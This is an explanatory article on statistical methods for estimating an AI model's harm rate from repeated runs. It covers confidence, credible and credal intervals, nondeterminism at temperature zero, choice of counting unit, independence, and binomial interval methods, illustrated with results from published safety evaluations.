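# Interval and credal estimates of how often an AI model behaves harmfully

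## What a harm rate is and what an interval around it can mean

When the evidence does not determine a single figure for how often an AI model behaves harmfully, researchers can give an interval or credal estimate. An interval estimate gives a lower and an upper value for the rate. A credal estimate starts from a set of probability distributions consistent with the evidence and takes the lowest and highest values for the rate that the set allows. Statisticians have used confidence intervals since the 1930s. Credal estimates come from imprecise probability, a field that goes back to the mathematician George Boole in the 1850s, but few researchers have so far applied it to language models.

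A language model can answer the same request safely once and harmfully the next time, so an evaluator can learn little from one test about the model's propensity. Propensity means how likely a model is to behave in a given way under given conditions, as opposed to what it is able to do. Evaluators have to estimate this rate from repeated trials.

### From tokens to a harm rate

A language model writes by drawing tokens, which are words or pieces of words, one at a time. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, set the process out in four steps. The model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It appends that token to the text, and the cycle begins again. It stops when it draws a marker for the end of the text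 or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole output $y$ in response to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} P(y_\ell \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{\ell-1})$$

One prompt can produce many different outputs, each with its own probability. Suppose a model opens with a refusal nine times in ten and with a willing answer one time in ten, and 30% of the willing answers contain something dangerous. The probability of a harmful output is then 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. In principle, an evaluator could compute this probability exactly for a real model by adding up the probabilities of all the harmful outputs. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>1000</sup> possible answers of 200 tokens, so the evaluator has to sample instead.

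A *run* is one complete output (or one complete episode, for a model that acts with tools), started in a fresh session under stated conditions. The *conditions* are everything the evaluator holds fixed between runs: model version, prompt, system prompt, sampling settings, tools and environment. A *judge*, which may be a person, a list of forbidden words or another model, then marks the output harmful or harmless. The *harm rate* is the probability that one run under those conditions produces an output that the judge marks harmful. If $h(y)=1$ stands for a verdict of harmful, then for a fixed prompt

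$$p = P(H=1) = \sum_{y:\,h(y)=1} P(y \mid x)$$

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) call the same quantity query-risk in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call it elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Jones and colleagues stress that a single output gives only a yes or a no, while the underlying probability can be anything from 0 to 1.

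The definition of a harm rate includes the judge. Angell and colleagues use a judge that scores each output on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and they count scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. Lowering the cutoff to 0.5 would define a different harm rate, which would be at least as high for the same model and prompt.

A model's responses to the same prompt can differ enough to change how a judge classifies them. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Temperature controls how freely the software strays from the most probable token, and a seed starts the random number generator. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts flipped, meaning that their verdicts differed between runs. Larsen counts any change among refusing, partly answering and complying, so not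 every flip is between safe and harmful. Some of the flips came from the changes in temperature, but 13% to 24% of prompts still flipped when temperature was held at 1.0 and only the seed changed. Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, 5% to 12% flipped, which Larsen attributes to rounding in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge.

Angell and colleagues sampled many more answers per prompt. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests and at first took only the answer built from the most probable tokens, which was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. Then they sampled 10,000 answers per request, and 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. So most of these requests have a harm rate above zero, though it is usually too low for a single answer to reveal. The 74.0% is not the share of answers that were harmful, because a request counts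 even if only one of its 10,000 answers was harmful.

The examples from here on use two invented results. Prompt A gave 3 harmful outputs in 100 runs, and Prompt B gave 0 in 100.

### Chance, ignorance and instability

The natural summary of prompt A is a harm rate of 3%, which already accounts for the randomness of each run. Someone who knew that the rate was exactly 3% still could not tell whether the next run would be harmful. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of a coin. After a thousand flips, an observer knows a great deal about the coin's bias, but the next flip is as random as before. Researchers call the randomness of the outcome aleatoric uncertainty, and ignorance of the underlying rate epistemic uncertainty. A single number is enough to express aleatoric uncertainty, and the interval around it expresses epistemic uncertainty.

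After 100 runs, the evaluator is still considerably uncertain about a prompt's harm rate. If the rate is exactly 3%, 100 runs produce exactly 3 harmful outputs only about 23% of the time. They produce six or more about 8% of the time and none about 5% of the time. Prompts A and B could therefore have the same harm rate, and reporting only "3%" or "0%" would misrepresent what the evaluator knows.

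A different trouble is that the rate may not hold still. If someone raises the temperature or rewrites the system prompt, the harm rate can change, and then there are several true rates and no single one for the runs to converge on. More runs cure ignorance of a fixed rate. They do not cure this. (Frequencies that wander without any visible change of conditions are a harder case, which the next section takes up.)

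The sentence "the model is harmful between 1% and 8% of the time" can be read in three ways. A product manager may take it to mean that the rate is 1% in some settings and 8% in others. A statistician is more likely to assume one fixed rate that the test was too small to estimate precisely. The range may also express someone's opinion. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assessor who puts the chance of inaccurate output between 25% and 50%, and presents this range as a statement of the assessor's beliefs rather than a frequency. The first reading calls for finding the settings with high rates, the second for running more tests, and the third for asking what the opinion is based on. The sentence also doesn't specify whether the rate is for one prompt or an average over many.

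Many evaluations report no range at all, so this ambiguity doesn't arise. In the studies of AI hiring tools that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, 75% of results had no estimate of variability.

### Five things an interval may stand for

- *Sampling error.* A confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that covers the true rate in at least a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. For prompt A the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard one for counts, gives 0.6% to 8.5%.
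- *Belief under one prior.* A prior is a distribution over the possible rates that stands for belief before the data come in, and a credible interval holds a stated share of belief about the rate, given one prior and the data. Under a prior that treats all rates from 0 to 100% alike, the 95% credible interval for prompt A is 1.1% to 8.4%.
- *The spread over several priors.* Analysts who start from different priors end with different estimates, and the range runs from the lowest of them to the highest. One family of priors puts the chance that prompt A's next run is harmful anywhere from 3.8% to 5.8%.
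- *Missing facts.* Identification bounds are the range of rates compatible with the data however many runs the evaluator makes, because some fact, such as a verdict, is missing. If the judge marks 3% of all runs harmful and returns no verdict on another 5%, the harm rate lies between 3% and 8%.
- *Real differences between conditions.* Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran the same prompts 100 times each at three temperatures and found failure rates of about 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0.

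The confidence interval and the credible interval for prompt A nearly coincide, and readers often confuse them. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, across many studies, produces intervals containing the true rate at least 95% of the time. That figure is not the probability that this particular interval contains the rate. A 95% credible interval does let the analyst say that the rate lies inside it with 95% probability, but the analyst has to choose a prior, which others may reject.

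More runs narrow both of these, and they narrow the spread over priors too. Identification bounds stay where they are. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, derives them by splitting the rate into the part that the data show and the part that they do not. Among runs with a verdict, the evaluator can learn the share that is harmful. Among runs without one, the share could be anything from none to all. Hence

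$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{verdict})\,P(\text{verdict}) \;\le\; p \;\le\; P(\text{harm} \mid \text{verdict})\,P(\text{verdict}) + P(\text{no verdict})$$

The gap closes if we assume that whether the judge gives a verdict is unrelated to whether the output is harmful. The rate is then 3/95, or about 3.2%. Manski objects that no data of this kind could refute such an assumption, and he proposes as a general law that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. The 3.2% depends entirely on this assumption. A judge may well give no verdict most often on borderline outputs, and then the true rate would be higher.

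More runs would not remove the differences in harm rate between Broadwater's temperatures either. A million runs at each setting would give more precise estimates of the three rates, but the range from the lowest to the highest would remain. The remedy in this case is to report each rate with its own conditions.

One published range can also combine several of the five. In practice, identification bounds are estimated from a finite sample, so both ends have sampling error, and *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* covers how to add it. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) instead reports two ranges separately. It gives unsafe-output rates with a 95% confidence interval, obtained by repeatedly resampling prompts from the test set while keeping each prompt's three outputs together. It also gives the spread across the three random seeds, with a warning that this spread "is not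 a confidence interval". A reader who mistook the seed spread for the confidence interval would confuse variation from repeating the test on the same prompts with variation from choosing other prompts.

### Credal sets, lower and upper probability

The spread over several priors is the least familiar of the five and has its own vocabulary. It also needs some justification, because a single flat prior is the obvious choice for an analyst who knows nothing about the rate.

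*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes the statistician Ronald Fisher, who held that not knowing the chances of two events is a different state of knowledge from knowing the chances to be equal. A flat prior represents both states in the same way. It also depends on how the question is put. Suppose an evaluator knows only that a harm rate lies between 1% and 100%. If she spreads her belief evenly over the rate, the probability that it is under 2% is about 1%. If she instead spreads her belief evenly over the average number of runs it takes to get one harmful output, which lies between 1 and 100, that probability is about 50%. Her evidence is the same in both cases and doesn't favour either prior.

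A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions, all of which one keeps because the evidence does not single one out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each member holds one complete set of opinions. The *lower probability* of an event $X$ is the smallest probability that any member of the set $\mathcal{P}$ gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest:

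$$\underline{P}(X) = \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} p(X), \qquad \overline{P}(X) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} p(X)$$

(If the values come arbitrarily close to a limit without reaching it, the limit replaces the minimum or maximum.) The lower and upper probabilities satisfy $\overline{P}(X) = 1 - \underline{P}(\text{not } X)$, so an upper probability of 6% for a harmful run is equivalent to a lower probability of 94% for a harmless one. When data arrive, Bayes' rule is applied to each distribution in the set, and the results form the new set.

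The set gives heads a probability of exactly 0.5 for a coin known to be fair, and can give anything from 0 to 1 for a coin of unknown bias. A single flat prior gives 0.5 for both. Defenders of single priors reply that a single prior still reflects the difference in how it responds to new evidence, since one more toss moves the estimate a long way for an untested coin but hardly at all after a hundred tosses. They are right, but an evaluator's readers usually see the estimate and not how it would have responded to further runs, which is a practical reason to print the range.

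The width of the range still doesn't measure how much evidence there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two equally reliable witnesses, one of whom says that a coin favours heads and the other that it favours tails. The range is wide because the evidence conflicts, even though it isn't scarce.

Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* popularized the term "imprecise probability" and drew the theory together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* lists John Maynard Keynes (1921), I. J. Good, Isaac Levi, Henry Kyburg, Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer among the forerunners.

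Recent work also uses credal sets inside language models. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026), the set contains probability distributions over a model's candidate answers, and the model commits to an answer only if no distribution in the set favours another. A credal set for a harm rate instead represents the evaluator's uncertainty about the model.

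### A coin with three heads in ten flips

The arithmetic is easiest to see with a coin. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses one to introduce HIP-LLM, a method for estimating how often language models fail at tasks, rather than how often they do harm. In the example, the coin lands heads 3 times in 10 flips, and the problem is to estimate its probability of heads.

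The priors are Beta distributions, a standard family of curves over the values from 0 to 1. Each has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, which act like heads and tails that the analyst has counted in advance; Beta(1, 1) is flat. Updating consists of adding the real counts to the imaginary ones. A prior Beta($a$, $b$) becomes Beta($a+3$, $b+7$), with the mean

$$\frac{3+a}{10+a+b}$$

This posterior mean is also the probability of heads on the next flip. It rises with $a$ and falls with $b$, so if each can take any value from 1 to 3, the mean is lowest at $a = 1, b = 3$ and highest at $a = 3, b = 1$.

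| Prior | Posterior mean |
|---|---|
| Beta(1, 3) | 4/14 = 0.29 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 4/12 = 0.33 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 5/14 = 0.36 |
| Beta(3, 3) | 6/16 = 0.38 |
| Beta(3, 1) | 6/14 = 0.43 |

The lower probability of heads is 0.29 and the upper probability is 0.43. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report 0.31 to 0.38 for the same data and priors. That range is too narrow, because the set of priors they describe includes Beta(1, 3) and Beta(3, 1), which both give probabilities outside it.

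The range 0.29 to 0.43 shows how much the estimate of the coin's bias depends on the choice of prior. It does not mean that the bias probably lies in that range. The bias is also uncertain under each prior, and with ten flips this uncertainty is much larger than the differences between the estimates. Under Beta(2, 2) alone, the 95% credible interval is 0.14 to 0.61.

With $n$ flips, the distance between the two corners is 2/($n$+4), which shrinks quickly as $n$ grows. The same priors applied to prompt A, with 3 harmful outputs in 100 runs, give 4/104 to 6/104, which is the 3.8% to 5.8% in the list of five above. That whole range lies above the observed rate of 3% because the prior means run from 25% to 75%, which is reasonable for a coin but strange for a model trained to refuse.

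## Fixing the conditions and the unit that is counted

An evaluator can estimate a single harm rate from prompt A's 3 harmful outputs in 100 runs only if every run had the same conditions and the evaluator counted the same kind of thing each time.

### What has to stay the same

No two runs take place under identical conditions. Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023) point out in *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability* that, in a deterministic world, truly identical conditions would produce the same outcome every time, so there would be no frequency to measure. They take "identical" to mean that the experimenter has held constant every factor judged relevant. The evaluator therefore needs a written list of the conditions, including the exact model version, the starting state of the environment and the dates of the runs.

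The wording of the prompt is another condition to fix. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) asked four models to answer each of 80 claims with a rhetorical fallacy, such as a personal attack on the speaker. GPT-5.5 never refused when the prompt cast it as a debate coach teaching students to recognize manipulation, but it refused 99.9% of the time when the user said they intended to manipulate an opponent.

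A company that hosts a model can update it silently, so test conditions can change even when the evaluator changes nothing. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of the safeguards around hosted models, tested 18 configurations on more than one day each. The share of successful attacks differed between days by 0 to 10 percentage points, with a median of 2. Part of that difference is chance, but the models' safety behaviour also changed measurably during the study. In the same study, two tests with identical recorded configurations could still be different experiments, because one had an extra system message that the configuration file did not cover.

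Providers also place filters around their models. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) counts refusals by the model separately from blocks by the provider, both out of the same total number of attempts. If an evaluator merges the two counts, the result describes the model and filter together, and it goes out of date as soon as the provider adjusts the filter.

An agent's tool results can also change between runs. An agent that searches the web on Monday and again on Friday may read different pages. The evaluator can hold this condition fixed by recording the search results once and replaying them in every run, but the evaluation then shows only how the agent behaves with those results.

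### Temperature zero does not make runs identical

Evaluators often set the temperature to 0 to remove chance, but on most servers the same prompt can still produce different text. Thinking Machines Lab (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, traced the main cause to how busy the server is.

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can matter. For example, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, but 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the software adds numbers. This shifts the token probabilities very slightly. Where two tokens are nearly tied, the shift can change which is more probable, and texts generated from the same prompt in different batches then diverge from that token on.

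The lab sent the open model Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that ignore batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two such versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its own server software.

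Differences in wording usually don't change the verdict. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), only 12% to 58% of temperature-0 answers were identical between runs, but just 1.0% to 4.3% of the verdicts changed.

At temperature 0, deterministic software gives the same output every time a prompt is run, so the prompt's measured harm rate can only be 0 or 100%, however many runs there are. The software is more useful above temperature 0, where LMSYS lets the evaluator set a separate random seed for each request. If the evaluator gives each of prompt A's 100 runs a different seed and publishes the seeds, another lab with the same setup can reproduce the three harmful outputs.

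### Choosing the unit and the question

The evaluator can count answers, whole conversations or whole agent episodes, and the rates will differ. If each answer independently has a 3% chance of being harmful, a conversation of ten answers contains at least one harmful answer with probability 1 − 0.97<sup>10</sup>, or about 26%. Real conversations don't follow this formula, because the model's earlier answers become part of its input, and one harmful answer may make the next more likely. An evaluator who wants a rate per conversation therefore has to run whole conversations.

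The evaluator must also decide in advance how to handle runs that break down. In *VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, the unit is a whole phone call, and 55 of the 3,300 calls never connected. The benchmark counts them as failures, which is reasonable when measuring task completion. In a harm test, counting them as harmful would overstate how often the model behaves harmfully, and counting them as harmless would understate it. The evaluator should repeat such runs or report them separately.

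An evaluator must also choose whether to estimate the rate for one prompt, the average over a fixed list of prompts, or the average over a population of uses from which the list is a sample. The precision of the estimate depends heavily on this choice, as a coding example shows. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks four times each in each of two sessions. The agent succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in the other. Across both sessions, it never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10.

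For these 128 tasks alone, the share solved has a standard deviation of about 1.0 percentage point, because only 35 of them gave mixed results. The standard binomial formula assumes that all 512 runs had the same probability of success, and gives 1.75 points. Both figures are too small for coding tasks in general, because chance also affected which tasks were included. The same data then imply a standard deviation of about 3.0 points, so quoting 1.0 in support of a general claim overstates the precision threefold.

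Averages also don't show how harm is distributed. Pooling prompts A and B gives 3 harmful outputs in 200 runs, or 1.5%, which may not be the rate for either prompt. Similarly, two models can both be harmful in 10% of runs on a list of 100 prompts when the first always fails on the same ten prompts and the second fails on every prompt one time in ten. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), addressed to the US standards agency, stresses that developers can target a fixed set of failures but not failures that vary from run to run. Someone trying to misuse the models who can make each request ten times will get a harmful output from the first model on 10% of the prompts, and from the second on about 65%.

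### What one run per prompt misses

With one run per prompt, these two models would look the same. Two studies by Keita Broadwater, from February and April 2026, test how much repeated runs add.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark based on risk categories in regulations and company policies. Each model answered each prompt three times at temperature 0, which is close to ordinary benchmark practice, and then 100 times. In the three-run test, Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989. In the 100-run test, Gemma failed in 19.5% of runs and GPT-OSS in 7.8%.

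Most of these failures contained no harmful content. Broadwater counts every output that the judge did not label safe and coherent, including gibberish and answers that avoid a harmful request without plainly refusing it. Harmful content appeared in 5.4% of Gemma's runs and 1.3% of GPT-OSS's.

The number of runs probably does not explain the contrast between the tests either. Three runs on each of 90 prompts give 270 outputs, and a smaller sample makes the average noisier without biasing it towards safety. The scoring gives half marks for an answer that avoids the request without refusing. If Gemma had behaved as it did in the long test, it should have scored about 0.88 in the short one, and chance is unlikely to raise this to 0.978. Something else probably differed between the two tests.

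A few runs per prompt don't reliably show which prompts are risky. In the April study, Broadwater found no failure in three runs for 81.7% of prompt-model pairs. But a prompt with a harm rate of 3% produces three harmless outputs 91% of the time, so those pairs could include many prompts like A.

Broadwater also reports that estimates settle after about 20 to 50 runs. This is partly because the 50th run can move a running average by at most two percentage points, whether or not that average is close to the true rate. A prompt with a 3% harm rate still has a 22% chance of producing no harmful output in 50 runs. To find rarer harms, Angell and colleagues took 10,000 samples per request.

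The refusal counts in *DeflectBench* suggest that for many prompts a single run is fairly representative. Kanke combined the 80 claims with 15 prompt wordings and ran each of the 1,200 combinations five times per model at temperature 1.0. GPT-5.5 refused all five times in 48.4% of combinations, never refused in 44.1%, and was mixed, refusing in some runs but not others, in the remaining 7.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 refused all five times in 39.6% of combinations, but refused in 47.3% of all runs. Because a mixed combination has at most four refusals, at least about 9.5% of Claude's combinations must have been mixed. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 hardly ever refused, and only 1.6% and 0.2% of their combinations were mixed.

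These are counts of refusals, which are common. Five runs provide much less information about rare harms. A prompt with a 3% harm rate would produce at least one harmful response in five runs only 14% of the time.

The amount of variation seems to differ between models too. In *DecoyCount* (2026), a visual counting test, the standard deviation over three repeats ranged from 0.19 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra to 2.47 for Kimi K3. Much of that thirteenfold difference could be due to chance, because with 18 combinations of model and condition and only three repeats of each, chance alone would typically make the largest standard deviation about nine times the smallest. But Kimi K3's results varied the most in every condition, which is harder to attribute to chance. An evaluator should therefore measure the variation separately for each model.

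### Independence between runs

Runs are independent if, once the harm rate is known, the outcome of one run gives no further information about the outcome of another. Most methods for computing an interval assume this. If runs come in groups that tend to turn out alike, they carry less information than their number suggests. For $n$ runs in groups of $m$, with a correlation of $\rho$ between runs in the same group, the effective number of runs is

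$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Ten batches of ten runs, with a correlation of 0.2 within each batch, give about as much information as 36 independent runs. Broadwater treats runs as independent but calls this an approximation, because temporary server conditions or rate limits could make outputs alike. The real uncertainty would then be larger than calculated.

One check is to look for duplicate outputs. If long outputs above temperature 0 match word for word, the server may be returning stored answers, or the evaluator may have reused a seed. Short refusals can match by coincidence. In the April study, Broadwater reports 100 unique samples out of 100 for every prompt and temperature. If this means 100 distinct texts, it would be surprising at temperature 0, where other researchers often got identical answers. The check may have counted records instead of distinct texts.

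The evaluator can detect drift by putting the runs in time order. Suppose all three of prompt A's harmful outputs fell in the second half of the test. This would be only weak evidence of drift, because if the order were random, all three would fall in the same half 24% of the time. If the evaluator had sent the runs in ten batches of ten and all three came from one batch, the evidence of a problem would be much stronger, since that happens by chance only 0.7% of the time. Prompt B produced no harmful outputs, but the evaluator can still check whether something measurable in every answer, such as its length, changed over time.

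It also helps to spread the runs over several days and compare the days. The two coding sessions in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* differed by 6 solved runs, or 0.8 of the standard deviation expected for such a difference. This is consistent with independence between the sessions, though a single pair is too little to detect a small drift. An evaluator comparing two models should alternate between them so that a change in the server affects both.

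If an agent saves a note in one episode and reads it in the next, the episodes are not independent. A hundred such episodes form one long history, and a single bad note could make dozens of them harmful. Files left in a shared workspace have the same effect. The evaluator can erase the memory and restore the environment before each episode, but the result is then the harm rate of an agent that starts fresh each time. If users will have an agent that keeps its memory, the evaluator should treat the whole history as the unit and run many separate histories, each from a clean start, although this requires far more episodes.

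### When the frequency does not settle

All of this assumes that the harm rate is fixed. Suppose instead that a model's harm rate is 1% for the first 100 runs, 5% for the next 1,000, 1% for the next 10,000, and keeps alternating, with each stretch ten times as long as the one before. The cumulative share of harmful outputs then keeps swinging between about 1.4% and 4.6%, however many runs the evaluator makes.

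Richard von Mises, who founded the strict frequency theory of probability in 1919, defined probability as the limit that such a share approaches. In this example the share has no limit, so on his definition there is no probability of harm. Walley and Fine (1982), in *Towards a Frequentist Theory of Upper and Lower Probability*, proposed that an interval of probabilities can be a property of the mechanism. The interval would describe how the model behaves, and would remain even if the evaluator knew everything about the model.

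Fröhlich and colleagues develop the idea without assuming any underlying probability. Let $r_n$ be the share of harmful outputs among the first $n$ runs. Then

$$\underline{P}(\text{harm}) = \liminf_{n\to\infty} r_n, \qquad \overline{P}(\text{harm}) = \limsup_{n\to\infty} r_n$$

The values that the share keeps returning to or approaching form a set of probabilities, called a credal set. The lowest is the lower probability and the highest is the upper probability. In the example they are 1.4% and 4.6%. If the share converges, the set contains only one value and the ordinary theory applies.

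They justify the upper probability by what it would cost to insure against the risk. If an insurer pays $100 for each harmful output and charges $3 per run, it will repeatedly fall into an average loss as the share of harmful outputs climbs towards 4.6%. The lowest premium that prevents this is about $4.64, which is $100 times the upper probability. They also prove the converse, that when the number of possible outcomes is finite, any credal set has a sequence of outcomes that yields the same upper and lower probabilities. So a set of probabilities that expresses someone's beliefs can also be read as a claim about frequencies.

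The theory concerns endless sequences, so applying it to 100 runs is risky. *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026) gives Walley and Fine's estimate of the lower probability, which is the lowest value the share reaches after an initial stretch. Suppose prompt A's harmful outputs came at runs 20, 45 and 90, and the evaluator ignores the share's first 49 values. The share then varies between 2.2% and 4.0%. A model with a constant harm rate of 3% could easily produce this range, so it is not evidence of instability. Fröhlich and colleagues concede that no finite amount of data can refute the assumption that frequencies converge. They ask whether convergence or divergence is the better idealization, and cite long series of measurements in which frequencies kept fluctuating.

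One objection to reporting a range is that a changing rate means changed conditions. If the provider updated the model in March and the rate rose from 1% to 5%, it is more useful to report the rates before and after the update. Fröhlich and colleagues answer that saying a probability varies over time doesn't explain what the probability at each moment means. If probability is a long-run frequency, it isn't defined for a single moment.

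This answer is weaker for language models than for most things. A language model computes a probability for every token, so a fixed model with a fixed prompt and judge has a definite harm rate even if nobody ever runs it. The answer is stronger when the outcome also depends on people, such as attackers who adapt their prompts and companies that respond with new filters, because no one can write down a probability for what they will do next.

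When the measured rate moves, the evaluator should first rule out chance. In twelve monthly batches of 100 runs, all at a constant rate of 3%, the observed rate would typically range from 0% or 1% in the best month to 6% or more in the worst. If chance is ruled out and the evaluator can identify what changed, they should split the data at that point. If no one can find the cause, they should report the rate for each period and the range across periods.

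## An interval from repeated runs of one prompt

If the evaluator holds the conditions fixed and the runs are independent, the number of harmful outputs follows a binomial distribution. A prompt with harm rate $p$ produces exactly $k$ harmful outputs in $n$ runs with probability

$$P(X=k)=\binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

The factor $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$ is the probability of one particular sequence with $k$ harmful outputs, and the binomial coefficient is the number of such sequences. The formula gives the probability of each count when the rate $p$ is known, but an evaluator has observed a count and wants to estimate $p$. Statisticians have several methods for doing this.

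### Why the textbook interval fails

Introductory textbooks take the observed share $\hat p$ and go 1.96 standard errors to either side:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

This method relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. For prompt A, it gives an interval of −0.3% to 6.3%, even though a harm rate can't be negative. For prompt B, all 100 outputs were harmless, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. But 100 harmless outputs don't prove that the model can never produce a harmful one.

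The binomial formula gives the probability that the interval contains the true rate. If the true rate is 3%, the interval from 100 runs contains it only 80% of the time, because it excludes 3% when the count of harmful outputs is 0, 1, or at least 9. If the true rate is 1%, the interval contains it only 63% of the time, mainly because 37% of such tests produce no harmful output and the interval then excludes 1%.

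Adding runs does not reliably improve coverage. For a true rate of 0.5%, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that coverage climbs to 94.5% at 591 runs and then drops to 79.2% at 592. It drops because a count of one in 592 runs gives an upper limit just below 0.5%, so the interval no longer contains the true rate. That count comes up about 15% of the time.

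In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the textbook interval on simulated evaluations of language models. They drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 1, generated 200 datasets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 results, the nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, also fell short of 95%. It cannot help with prompt B, because any resample of 100 harmless outputs is also 100 harmless outputs.

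The 92.5% figure makes the textbook interval look better than it would for harm rates, because most of the simulated rates were far from zero. The paper's full title warns against using the central limit theorem with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", though Bowyer and colleagues say they have no exact threshold in mind. A few hundred runs are not enough for rare harms, as the drop at 592 shows, because the interval's reliability depends on how many harmful outputs the evaluator can expect to see. The textbook interval works well in large samples, but the alternatives work equally well there and take one line of code.

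### Three better intervals

The Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934, contains every rate at which the observed count would not be surprisingly low or surprisingly high. To find the upper limit $p_U$, raise the rate until a count of $x$ or fewer has a probability of only 2.5%. To find the lower limit $p_L$, reduce the rate until a count of $x$ or more has a probability of only 2.5%:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{n-k}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{n-k}=0.025$$

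For prompt A, the solutions are 8.5% and 0.62%. A harm rate of 8.5% would give three or fewer harmful outputs in 2.5% of tests, and a rate of 0.62% would give three or more in 2.5% of tests.

The construction guarantees that the interval misses the true rate at most 5% of the time, whatever that rate is. Suppose the true rate is $p$. The upper limit falls below $p$ only if the count is so low that, at rate $p$, a count that low or lower has a probability under 2.5%. The counts that cause this error therefore have a combined probability under 2.5%. The same argument holds for the lower limit, so the two errors together have a probability of at most 5%. The interval usually misses less often than that, because counts are whole numbers and the probabilities rarely equal exactly 2.5%.

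Software computes the two limits as quantiles of the Beta($x$, $n-x+1$) and Beta($x+1$, $n-x$) distributions, so the interval can also be read as a set of posteriors.

Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the bell curve but computes the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the observed share. It contains every $p$ for which $|\hat p-p|\le z\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, with $z=1.96$. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$, whose solutions are

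$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The Jeffreys interval is a credible interval with a Beta(½, ½) prior, which is equivalent to counting half a harmful and half a harmless output before the first run. For $x$ harmful outputs in $n$ runs, the limits of the 95% interval are the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of Beta($x+½$, $n-x+½$) (*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, 2013).

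| Method | Prompt A (3 in 100) | Prompt B (0 in 100) | Coverage if the true rate is 1% | Coverage if the true rate is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | −0.3% to 6.3% | 0% to 0% | 63% | 80% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.6% to 8.5% | 0% to 3.6% | 98% | 99% |
| Wilson | 1.0% to 8.5% | 0% to 3.7% | 92% | 97% |
| Jeffreys | 0.9% to 7.8% | 0% to 2.5% | 98% | 92% |

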